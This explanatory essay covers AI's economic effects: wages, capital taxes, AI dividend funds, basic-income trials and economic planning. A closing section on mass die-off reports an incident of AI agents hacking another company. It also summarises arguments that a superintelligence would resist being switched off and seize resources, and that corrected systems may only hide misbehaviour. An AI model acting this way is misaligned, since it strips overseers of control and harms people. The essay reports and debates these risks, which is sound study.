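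One reason is that people may keep paying for work done by humans. Trammell himself thinks it is too quick to infer a tiny labour share from full automation. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning a machine's version would not be the same good. A fan may want to watch a human play football even if a robot plays better. If everyone spent a tenth of their income on such things, labour's share could never fall below about 10%. In the worked example with 100 units of capital, a tenth of output would be about 3, six times the original wage.

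Korinek and Suh consider a similar case, in which society reserves some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing even once machines can technically do everything. But when they simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth, the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had. It is also uncertain whether demand for human services would be large enough, or whether most people could supply them. *keeping capital is the challenge* accepts that labour will always have some value but warns that this value may be too low for people to sell their work.

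Another reply is that AI will create new bottlenecks. Once thinking is cheap, profits should go to the owners of whatever remains scarce, perhaps energy, land or minerals, and they may not be today's richest investors. That could break up existing fortunes, but it would do little for people who live on wages. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their business-as-usual scenario and give its owners a tenth of output. In this version, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always require people. This happens because the fixed resource slows the accumulation of capital, so automation outpaces it.

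The wage in this model is measured in goods, so it already accounts for falling prices, and a collapse means that workers can buy less. Workers do better if AI also automates research and makes the whole economy more productive. With the paper's parameters, productivity would have to rise nearly threefold to bring a collapsed wage back to its starting level. That is conceivable in an economy where machines do the research, although housing in a popular city would still be expensive.

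Finally, fortunes may disperse as heirs divide them, waste them or give them away. Dividing a fortune between two heirs every thirty years cuts the growth of each heir's wealth by about 2.3 percentage points a year. That offsets most of the growth if wealth grows by 3% a year, but little of it if wealth grows by 18%. The reduction disappears if the heirs of rich families marry each other and each couple has two children. Taxes and confiscation could disperse wealth much faster than inheritance, but they depend on politics.

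### What economists expected in early 2026

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey on these questions. The team conducted it for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, so the sample may be unusual in ways that reweighting cannot correct.

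The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI had to do a task as cheaply and reliably as people do today for the ability to count, but employers did not have to be using AI for it.

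On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These are their median forecasts for the United States in 2050:

| | Recent figure | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
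| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income (after inflation) | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The 14% is the probability that AI reaches the rapid level by 2030, not the probability of the outcomes in the last column. Even economists who assume rapid progress are very unsure of its effects. Their typical range for growth is 1% to 7%, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives a range of 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the workforce. Part of the decline in that share comes from an ageing population. Karger and colleagues attribute about ten million lost jobs to AI, based on the difference between the slow and rapid forecasts.

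Even the last column describes a fairly mild form of continuation. The rich pull further ahead, but the typical household also gains, and most adults still work. Growth is far slower than in Korinek and Suh's AGI simulations. An economy growing 3.5% a year becomes 2.4 times as large in 25 years, while one growing 18% a year becomes 63 times as large.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between "most tasks" and "all tasks", because the few tasks left to people can hold back everything else. The economists also expected companies to take decades to adopt AI fully, as they did with electricity, and mentioned shortages of energy and chips. The basic version of Korinek and Suh's model has no such delays, so its timing is too fast, but a twenty-year delay would not prevent the same outcome later in the century. Even economists with similar views on AI progress disagreed widely about its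 effects. The researchers calculate that the disagreement about the long run is mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

### What the job figures can and cannot reveal

Karger and colleagues review labour-market evidence up to early 2026, which shows some disruption but no general collapse in work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Pay in those occupations had risen, which would fit with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not closely linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed industries had lagged behind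 the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

By one estimate, Americans used generative AI in about 3% of their working hours in 2024. The economists expected that share to reach 10% by 2030, or 24% if progress was rapid. With so little use at the start, even a powerful technology's effects would have been hard to detect in national statistics. In February 2026, 62% of American adults were working or looking for work, only slightly fewer than a year earlier.

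These figures fit the economists' forecasts, but they do not rule out a later collapse in wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they fall, and in the first table above they are still close to their peak when machines can do three-quarters of all tasks. We would therefore expect healthy wages today whether pay later keeps rising or collapses. A better indicator would be a labour share that fell quickly while returns on capital stayed high despite heavy investment. This would suggest that machines had begun to replace workers instead of making them more productive.

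### Could continuation last a century?

If AI stalls, or if machines never learn to do a long tail of human tasks, continuation could last for a very long time, because owners would still need workers and pay them wages. Markets and private property have survived the arrival of steam power, electricity and computers under those conditions.

Full automation looks much less stable. Growth of 18% a year for a century would multiply output about 15 million times, and land, minerals or energy would surely run short before then. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, growth eventually stops and wages stay low. Most people would then have neither a large income nor the prospect of a larger one, while the owners of scarce resources kept collecting their share.

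Ownership would also have to survive a hundred years of politics. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists what Trammell and Patel's default outcome requires: AI has to help make the world more stable so that families can pass on their wealth, machines have to replace all labour, and the world has to go on supporting human life. American history gives some reason to doubt the first condition. The richest tenth's share of the country's wealth fell from about 80% in the late 1930s to 63% in 1985. But this happened when employers and armies needed large numbers of people, and it might be harder to repeat if they did not.

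If most people lost their wages but could still vote, they would have strong reasons to tax capital or claim part of it. Some of the survey's respondents thought rapid progress would make a universal basic income inevitable. If the majority succeeded, continuation would turn into redistributive socialism. If owners could ignore the majority, continuation might last longer, but the owners would probably depend on AI systems to run their companies and protect their property. Owners who insisted on approving every decision could fall behind those who let the machines decide, and over several generations human control might become a formality.

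The Centre for Future Generations goes further and claims that no business-as-usual scenario exists. That claim is too strong, because AI could still stall. But if machines do nearly all the work, a minority owns them and humans still hold power, that arrangement will last only as long as the majority accepts its position and the machines keep obeying. It could last for decades but seems unlikely to last a century.

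## Redistributive socialism: the output of machines is shared

If voters who have lost their wages win a share of what the machines produce, that share might be a comfortable income or very little. The people who control the machines might also find a way to stop paying it later.

### Who owns, who decides and who gets what

Three quite different arrangements count as redistributive socialism.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who decides what they produce | What a household receives |
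|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Private shareholders | Companies, guided by prices and profit | A regular payment that the government funds from taxes |
| Public or universal ownership | A state fund, or all citizens through personal shareholdings | Company managers, who answer to the fund or to the citizens | A dividend that rises and falls with profits |
| Planned production | The state or the community | A planning authority | Goods, or an allowance to spend on them |

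Transfers change the least, and they can leave a lot of inequality because owners keep whatever the government does not tax. Public ownership gives people a claim on profits before any tax, but also a share of the losses. Both keep markets, and a country could combine them by taxing private companies while a public fund held some of their shares. Planned production abolishes the market for machines and materials, so it faces an objection that largely does not apply to the other two.

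### What a tax on capital could pay

Suppose capital earns 80% of all income and the government taxes capital income at 50%. The revenue is 40% of national income, enough to pay everyone 40% of the average income. If output per person has grown fivefold, this payment is twice the old average income (0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2), so someone with no job and no savings would be better off than the average person used to be. Without the growth, the same tax would fund a payment of only 40% of the old average.

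Fivefold growth takes about ten years at the 18% annual rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI simulations, but 47 years at the 3.5% that economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected under rapid AI progress. A generous payment could therefore come long after people had lost their wages.

The calculation also assumes that the government collects the full tax and hands all of it out. The table relaxes those assumptions one after another, using invented figures:

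| Assumption, added to those above it | Payment (old average income = 1) |
|---|---|
| The government collects 50% of all capital income | 2.0 |
| Owners hide a quarter of their capital income | 1.5 |
| Owners also move a fifth of the machines abroad | 1.2 |
| The government spends a third of the revenue on hospitals, schools and other services | 0.8 |

At the last figure, the 20% of income that still goes to labour would equal the old average income per person (0.2 × 5 = 1). If people shared the remaining work fairly evenly, most would earn more from their jobs than they received from the government. Under the sorting test, this society would then count as continuation with a large welfare state.

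Raising the tax rate would make up some of the loss, but it would also give owners more reason to hide their income or leave. Governments can limit this by agreeing on a common rate. In 2021 more than 130 countries endorsed a minimum tax on large multinational companies, but the rate was 15%, far below 50%.

Countries without AI companies would have much less to share. Suppose output per person in one of them has risen by only half, and its government can tax capital income equal to 20% of national income. The same 50% tax would pay each person 0.15 of the old average income (0.2 × 0.5 × 1.5), less than a thirteenth of the payment in the first example. Its people could ask richer countries for a share, but they have no vote there.

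### What to tax as wages shrink

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how governments could raise money in such an economy. Wage taxes soon stop raising enough. If labour's share of output is s, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls, a tax on wages can raise at most s / (1 + εs) of output. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 43% of output when labour's share is 55%, 18% when the share is 20%, and 5% when the share is 5%.

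They would replace most of this revenue with a tax on consumption, because it discourages investment less than a tax on capital income does. Suppose someone has $100 that would earn 10% in a year. A 50% tax on capital income cuts the return to 5%, so saving becomes less attractive. A consumption tax that doubles all prices halves what the money can buy in both years. The $100 buys $50 worth of goods today or, if invested, $55 worth next year, so the return on saving is still 10%. In effect, the government takes half of all existing wealth without reducing anyone's incentive to build more machines.

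In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a government could keep raising the consumption tax and return the money in equal payments until everyone consumed nearly the same amount. Real governments would have to stop much earlier, because people would evade the tax, buy on the black market or make more things at home. Once the consumption tax reaches its limit, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on ordinary capital income is justified despite the damage to investment.

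Consumption taxes usually take the largest share of income from poor people, who spend most of it. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that these taxes reduce income inequality in a partly automated economy if the revenue pays for a universal basic income. They also suit countries without AI companies, because governments can collect the tax from domestic buyers wherever the seller is based.

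Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents heavily. A rent is a return above what the owner needed to make the investment worthwhile. Land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits earn rents because nobody can make more of them, so taxing them does not reduce the supply. An AI company with a monopoly may earn rents too, but these are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

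Korinek and Lockwood are less keen on taxing robots or computing power, because this discourages companies from investing in them. Taxing a chatbot subscription or a robot cleaning service that a household buys is different, since it works like any other sales tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) is more favourable to taxing AI itself, and concludes that such a tax becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. The two positions can be reconciled, because Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing machines can steer companies towards technology that helps workers, but only until labour has lost most of its value.

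A consumption tax fails if the income is never spent on consumption. A few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all their profits, or AI systems might use the resources for aims of their own. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI capital directly, at a rate that balances revenue now against leaving capital to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Another plausible set of assumptions gives about 11%. The government must be strong enough to collect the tax, which it could not do under machine rule.

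### Public wealth funds and AI dividends

A government that owns shares in AI companies receives part of the profits without taxing them. Korinek and Lockwood see these shares as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little but taxes on wages still bring in money, and if AI replaces workers, the shares gain value as revenue from those taxes falls. Buying the shares early matters because a government that waits until after the boom will have to pay much more.

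Several politicians and companies proposed schemes of this kind in 2026. The most drastic came from the US senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Newsday, 2026), those with annual sales above $200 million (Fortune, 2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend.

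The arithmetic is roughly right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But a household of three would receive $3,000 a year, less than 4% of the median household income. The fund would have to be twenty times as large to pay each person $20,000, so the bill alone would leave the United States firmly in continuation. Another drawback, which Korinek and Lockwood point out, is that investors may regard a surprise levy on existing shares as expropriation. Investors who have lost half their shares may expect to lose more, and so invest elsewhere.

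In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund. Progress's *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* sets out the principle that the state should keep a stake or a royalty when public investment, data or infrastructure helps a company succeed. The proposal would tax exceptional monopoly profits but spare productive investment, which is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. The dividends could go into savings accounts for young people. The model is Norway, which put its oil revenue into a public fund while Britain spent its own on tax cuts.

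AI companies have also made proposals. OpenAI suggested a wealth fund that would pass the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens, along with higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) goes further in one respect by committing the company's own shares. Subject to stockholder approval, 5% will go to a new fund, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make direct payments to particular groups, but Anthropic will own it and no household will have a right to a payment, so it is closer to corporate charity than to a guaranteed share.

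Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Whatever the companies' motives, any government that pays its citizens from AI profits through a public fund loses money, and perhaps votes, when it restricts a dangerous but profitable system.

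### What cash payments have done so far

OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, organised one of the largest trials of a guaranteed income. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* traces the project to Altman's belief that people may need a basic income as AI takes their jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports how the trial affected work. For three years, 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in two US states received $1,000 a month with no conditions, which raised a typical household's income by about 40%. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. All participants were aged 21 to 40 at the start.

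Recipients worked somewhat less. Compared with the control group:

- the share who were working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower
- they worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much
- their own income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower

For each dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less. People used the free time mostly for leisure. They did not find better jobs or clearly start more businesses, although younger recipients may have studied more. They reported greater wellbeing in the first year but not in the second or third. Because 96% of participants still answered the surveys at the end, the results are more reliable than those of the American income experiments of the 1970s.

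Alaska offers a much longer test. In the 1970s its legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million, and voters responded by setting up a permanent fund to invest part of the royalties. Since 1982 the fund has paid every resident, including children, a yearly dividend. The dividend has usually exceeded $1,000 per person since 1996 and comes to about $3,900 for an average family.

Because almost all Alaskans receive the dividend, no group of Alaskans can serve as a control. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared the state with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted mixture of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. For the employment rate, the mixture was mainly Utah and Wyoming. The paper found no effect on employment, but the share of the population in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points,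 or 17%.

Research on lottery winners implies that Alaska's dividend should have lowered the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that Alaskans' spending created enough local jobs to offset this. In support, they find signs that people worked less in industries that sell outside the state, but almost no effect in industries that depend on local customers. They treat this evidence as suggestive. They also compare Alaska with a mixture of other states, which can never match it exactly.

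Neither case tests a world without jobs. Alaskans live mainly on wages, and participants in the OpenResearch trial knew that their payments would end after three years. Both studies measure how much work people give up when they have some extra money and can still find a job. If machines did nearly everything, whether people wanted to work less would matter far less than whether the payment covered their needs, whether they found something worthwhile to do, and whether the government kept paying. A trial in which outside donors send money to 1,000 people cannot show whether a government would keep paying.

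### Why would the owners share?

Ruling classes have often shared their wealth because they feared revolt. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed this argument in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and later in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise them money, but they can break that promise once the unrest fades. Giving the poor the vote is more credible because it lets them decide on future taxes themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Britain expanded voting rights in the nineteenth century.

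In a simple version of their model, a successful revolt lets the poor take everything that the fighting does not destroy. The poor therefore gain from a revolt if the rich's share of income is larger than the fraction of the economy that would be destroyed. If the rich receive half of all income and a revolt would destroy 30% of the economy, the poor would go from 50% of the original income to 70%. If the owners of machines receive 80% of income, the poor would gain more, going from 20% to 70%.

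Greater inequality by itself should therefore make owners more willing to share. But AI could also make a revolt less likely to succeed or more destructive. If machines guarded the data centres and always obeyed orders, a revolt might fail. Or it might succeed but destroy 95% of the economy, which would leave the poor with 5% of the original income instead of 20%. A strike would also be useless if nobody needed the poor's work.

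Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this loss of bargaining power to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil revenue depend little on their citizens and so often do little for them. Governments and companies that earn their revenue from AI would have the same incentives, only stronger, because AI would replace people's work as well as their taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, wider access to the technology and stronger democratic institutions. The first recommendation would preserve people's bargaining power by keeping their work valuable. It would fail if machines eventually did everything better and more cheaply, and only then would most people depend entirely on a guaranteed share.

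One reply is that people in democracies already have the vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and Alaskan voters set up their fund soon after the state's oil boom began. These examples suggest that a society can escape the resource curse if ordinary people have power before the money arrives. They are weaker evidence about AI, because oil never replaced Norway's soldiers, teachers or police. If timing matters that much, people should try to secure their share while employers and armies still need them, and in a form that later governments could not easily undo.

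Another reply is that sharing would cost the owners very little. After fivefold growth, giving everyone the old average income takes 20% of output. After 25 years of growth at 18% a year, it takes less than 2%. Even fairly selfish owners might pay that to avoid conflict. But help often doesn't arrive even when it is cheap, as many of the world's poorest people find today, and givers can stop whenever they like. For example, Elon Musk intends to give every child in America one share in his company SpaceX, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*, but that gift would not entitle a child to another share.

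Moral norms may also restrain owners. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, although enslaved people had no votes and abolition was expensive. The example is only partly encouraging, because Parliament compensated the slave owners and not the people they had enslaved, and a large revolt in Jamaica had recently made slavery harder to maintain. Votes are probably the strongest protection of the three, because they do not depend on the owners' goodwill. But they work only if the police and the army enforce laws that the owners dislike, and machines in those roles would do so only if an elected government controlled them.

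### Could AI plan an economy?

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises raised an objection to planned production in 1920. If the state owns all machines and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then cannot tell whether copper is worth more in power lines or in data centres. They could count the tonnes of copper each project needs, but they would not know what society gave up by using it there.

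The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for copper, then raise it if factories wanted more than was available or lower it if copper piled up. State-owned factories would follow rules that imitated competition, while households chose their own jobs and purchases and received a "social dividend" from publicly owned capital. Lange's socialism therefore resembles public ownership with dividends as much as it resembles central planning. In a 1960s essay, he added that a computer could solve the necessary equations almost at once.

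The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought that Lange had misunderstood the problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and buyers around the world use less of it without having to know why. No central office could collect everything those buyers know in time to tell each of them what to do.

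AI mostly removes the difficulty of calculation. An optimisation program can estimate how much extra output one more tonne of copper would allow, which serves part of the purpose of a market price. AI also weakens Hayek's objection, because sensors and purchase records capture many details that no planner in 1945 could have seen. Korinek and Lockwood similarly argue that governments design taxes around what they cannot observe about people, and that this limit may matter less with very capable AI.

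Other parts of the objection still hold. A factory manager who wants a larger allocation can still exaggerate what the factory needs, and an AI manager might do the same if its instructions rewarded output. People often discover what they want only when they have to choose between real alternatives at real prices. The economy would also grow more complicated as companies and households used AI, so planning it would keep getting harder. A program can maximise output only after someone has decided how to value hospitals against holidays, which is a political question. Planning by AI could probably work much better than Soviet planning did, but nobody has shown that it would beat markets that also use AI. Transfers and dividends can share the output without central planning, so there is little reason to take the risk.

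### The power to stop the payments

Hayek's other warning applies to all three arrangements. He argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that whoever controls the means of living also controls what people can do with their lives. A worker who offends an employer today can look for another job, but someone who lives entirely on a government payment has no other income. An official could threaten to withhold that payment from protesters or people who voted against the government.

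Payments that look unconditional can have conditions. Alaska requires a year's residence for its dividend and denies it to people who spent the previous year in prison for a felony. These rules hardly threaten democracy, and losing $1,000 or $2,000 would not ruin most Alaskans. The same exclusion would be far more serious if the dividend were someone's only income. Under the Sanders bill, the fund would be run by a seven-person commission chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, which would have a lot of power if the whole population came to depend on the fund.

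A constitution could guarantee everyone the same payment and leave officials no discretion over it. Several independent funds could each provide part of the payment, so that no single body could cut off a person's whole income. Personal shareholdings, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital, go further because each citizen would own the source of the income. But owners can sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a small number of people ended up controlling much of the country's industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but people would then have to trust the government to keep the ban and to leave their names on the register.

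## Mass die-off: how AI could contribute to deaths on a global scale

AI could contribute in four ways to a mass die-off, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within about five years. AI systems with goals of their own could kill people. People could use AI to make weapons of mass death. AI could make a war between great powers more likely or deadlier. Finally, if people had no income except a share of what machines produce, whoever cut off that share could leave them to starve.

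The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The influenza pandemic of 1918 and the Second World War each killed roughly 3% of the world's population. The Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, although records from outside Europe are too poor to confirm this. Anyone who expects a mass die-off therefore has to explain how AI would help cause a disaster that kills about three times as large a share of the population as the worst disasters of the twentieth century did.

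### AI systems with goals of their own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the strongest case for this path in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than all of humanity, built with anything like current methods. Their argument has five steps:

1. Engineers do not design a modern AI system piece by piece. They "grow" it by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can read its plans from those numbers.
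2. Training therefore produces goals that only roughly match what the engineers wanted. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none.
3. A superintelligence with almost any strange goal would want energy and raw materials, and would want to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. Without hating anyone, it might kill people as a precaution, or cover the planet with factories until nobody could live there.
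4. People would lose the conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say exactly how, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win.
5. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence.

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* mentions the book's further claim that goals set in training would stop mattering once a system could rewrite itself.

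This path ends in a mass die-off only if someone builds such a system, its goals conflict with human interests, and people fail to correct it in time. The system must also use its power in ways that kill people, on purpose or as a side effect. Critics dispute nearly all of these conditions. The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, objects to the comparison with evolution because engineers can test and study the systems they train. He adds that an AI with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily be murderous. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that the argument relies on a very sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. If AI improved gradually, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) places Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, among those who think the risk of an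 unstoppable takeover is overblown. He considers centralised control of AI a bigger danger.

Failures in weaker systems already support the claim that a system may do serious harm in pursuit of an ordinary task. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into another company to solve a problem. The incident is also the sort of warning that Collier's objection relies on, since people survived it and could respond. But a system that behaves well after being corrected may have become safer, or only better at hiding what it does, and current tests cannot reliably distinguish the two.

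The weakest step in the argument is probably the last, from taking control to killing people. A system that ran the world could leave people alive and give up little by doing so, which would be machine rule instead of a die-off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that did not care about people at all would not give up even that much. Their reply holds only if training leaves the system with no concern for people, and nobody knows whether it would.

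### Weapons that people make with AI's help

Engineered diseases are the main worry because they spread by themselves, so a small group could in principle kill far more people than it could reach directly. The group would have to want deaths on that scale, get knowledge or skills from AI that it lacked, and then make and release the disease. Doctors and governments would also have to fail to contain it.

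Very few groups want to start an epidemic, partly because it would kill their own supporters. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. Those attempts failed, and the cult turned to nerve gas, killing more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. With AI that could correct its scientists' mistakes, the cult might have killed far more people.

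In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI gives beginners practical laboratory skills. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

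The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, and the trial therefore found no significant benefit. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

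With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a real effect. Its main result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or with more than doubling it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no similar trial has yet tested later ones. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

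Hong and colleagues studied beginners, who still struggled with the physical work, while Anthropic's warning is about groups that already have money and equipment. Beginners are most likely to fail at the laboratory work. A government or a rich organisation is more likely to lack a motive, because a disease that killed 800 million people would be very hard to keep away from its own population.

### A war between great powers

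In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If AI sped up the warning and the response, an officer in that position would have less time to question the warning. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders could keep to that agreement and still be badly misled if AI systems chose which information reached them.

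AI could also give governments reasons to attack deliberately. If a rival's AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers in huge amounts of sensor data, that country might fear losing the weapons it would need to retaliate and fire them early in a crisis. A country might also attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. A policy meant to prevent the first path could have the same effect. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if countries break limits on computing power, others should be ready to destroy their data centres by air strike, as the International Business Times notes. A country with nuclear weapons might strike back.

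To cause a mass die-off this way, AI would have to tip a crisis into war, the war would have to become a large nuclear exchange, and far more people would have to die than the explosions alone would kill. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly, less than half the threshold. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and ruin harvests, and they estimated that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have modelled a smaller nuclear war and found that much less soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling.

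The most doubtful part is whether AI would be the deciding cause. Nuclear-armed states could fight such a war without AI, and they have avoided one since 1945. The definition of a mass die-off requires only that AI play a part, so a nuclear war over a disputed border might count if AI had chosen some of the targets. Estimates of the risk should separate wars that AI causes from wars in which armies merely use it.

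### People whom the owners no longer need

In Peter Frase's exterminism, a rich minority no longer needs workers and will not share scarce resources. The scenario does not depend on AI malfunctioning or rebelling. The New Statesman quotes Frase's fear that automation "makes the great mass of people superfluous" to the ruling elite. It also mentions drones and "killer robots" as ways for individuals to distance themselves from the killing.

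People can starve even when there is enough food. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that rural labourers died because food prices rose far faster than their wages, and that a food shortage was not the main cause. In an automated economy, someone with no wage, no savings and no guaranteed payment would be in a similar position, however much the machines produced. Sen also argued that famines do not happen in working democracies, because governments that face elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent them.

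For AI to cause a mass die-off in this way, machines would have to replace nearly all workers, including soldiers and police, and the majority would have to lose its political power. The machines' owners would then have to kill people or let them die, quickly enough for the deaths to pass a tenth of humanity in five years. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, a writer and lawyer who is suing several AI companies, argues that as wealth becomes concentrated, citizens who lose their economic relevance also lose their political relevance. But he does not predict mass killing, and calls literal human extinction "esoteric".

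The owners' motive is the weakest part of this scenario. Sharing would cost them very little once output had grown many times over, so it would be strange to let billions of people die to save the money. Frase answers that some resources would stay scarce, and machines that multiplied quickly would indeed compete with people for land and energy. Fear is a more convincing motive, because owners who expected a revolt, and had machines to fight for them, might decide to attack first. Slow neglect, which the sorting test counts as continuation, seems more likely than a die-off driven by either motive.

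### What forecasters and researchers estimate

The best-known attempt to separate a partial die-off from extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer, according to the blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). These are the median forecasts for the period to 2100, with the all-cause figures as in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

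| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both the superforecasters and the specialists thought that AI was several times more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction. Globaia spreads their extinction forecasts over 75 years, which turns the superforecasters' 0.38% into a risk of about 1 in 20,000 a year and the specialists' 3% into about 1 in 2,500. For comparison, Globaia puts the risk we tolerate of an existing dam failing at 1 in 10,000 a year.

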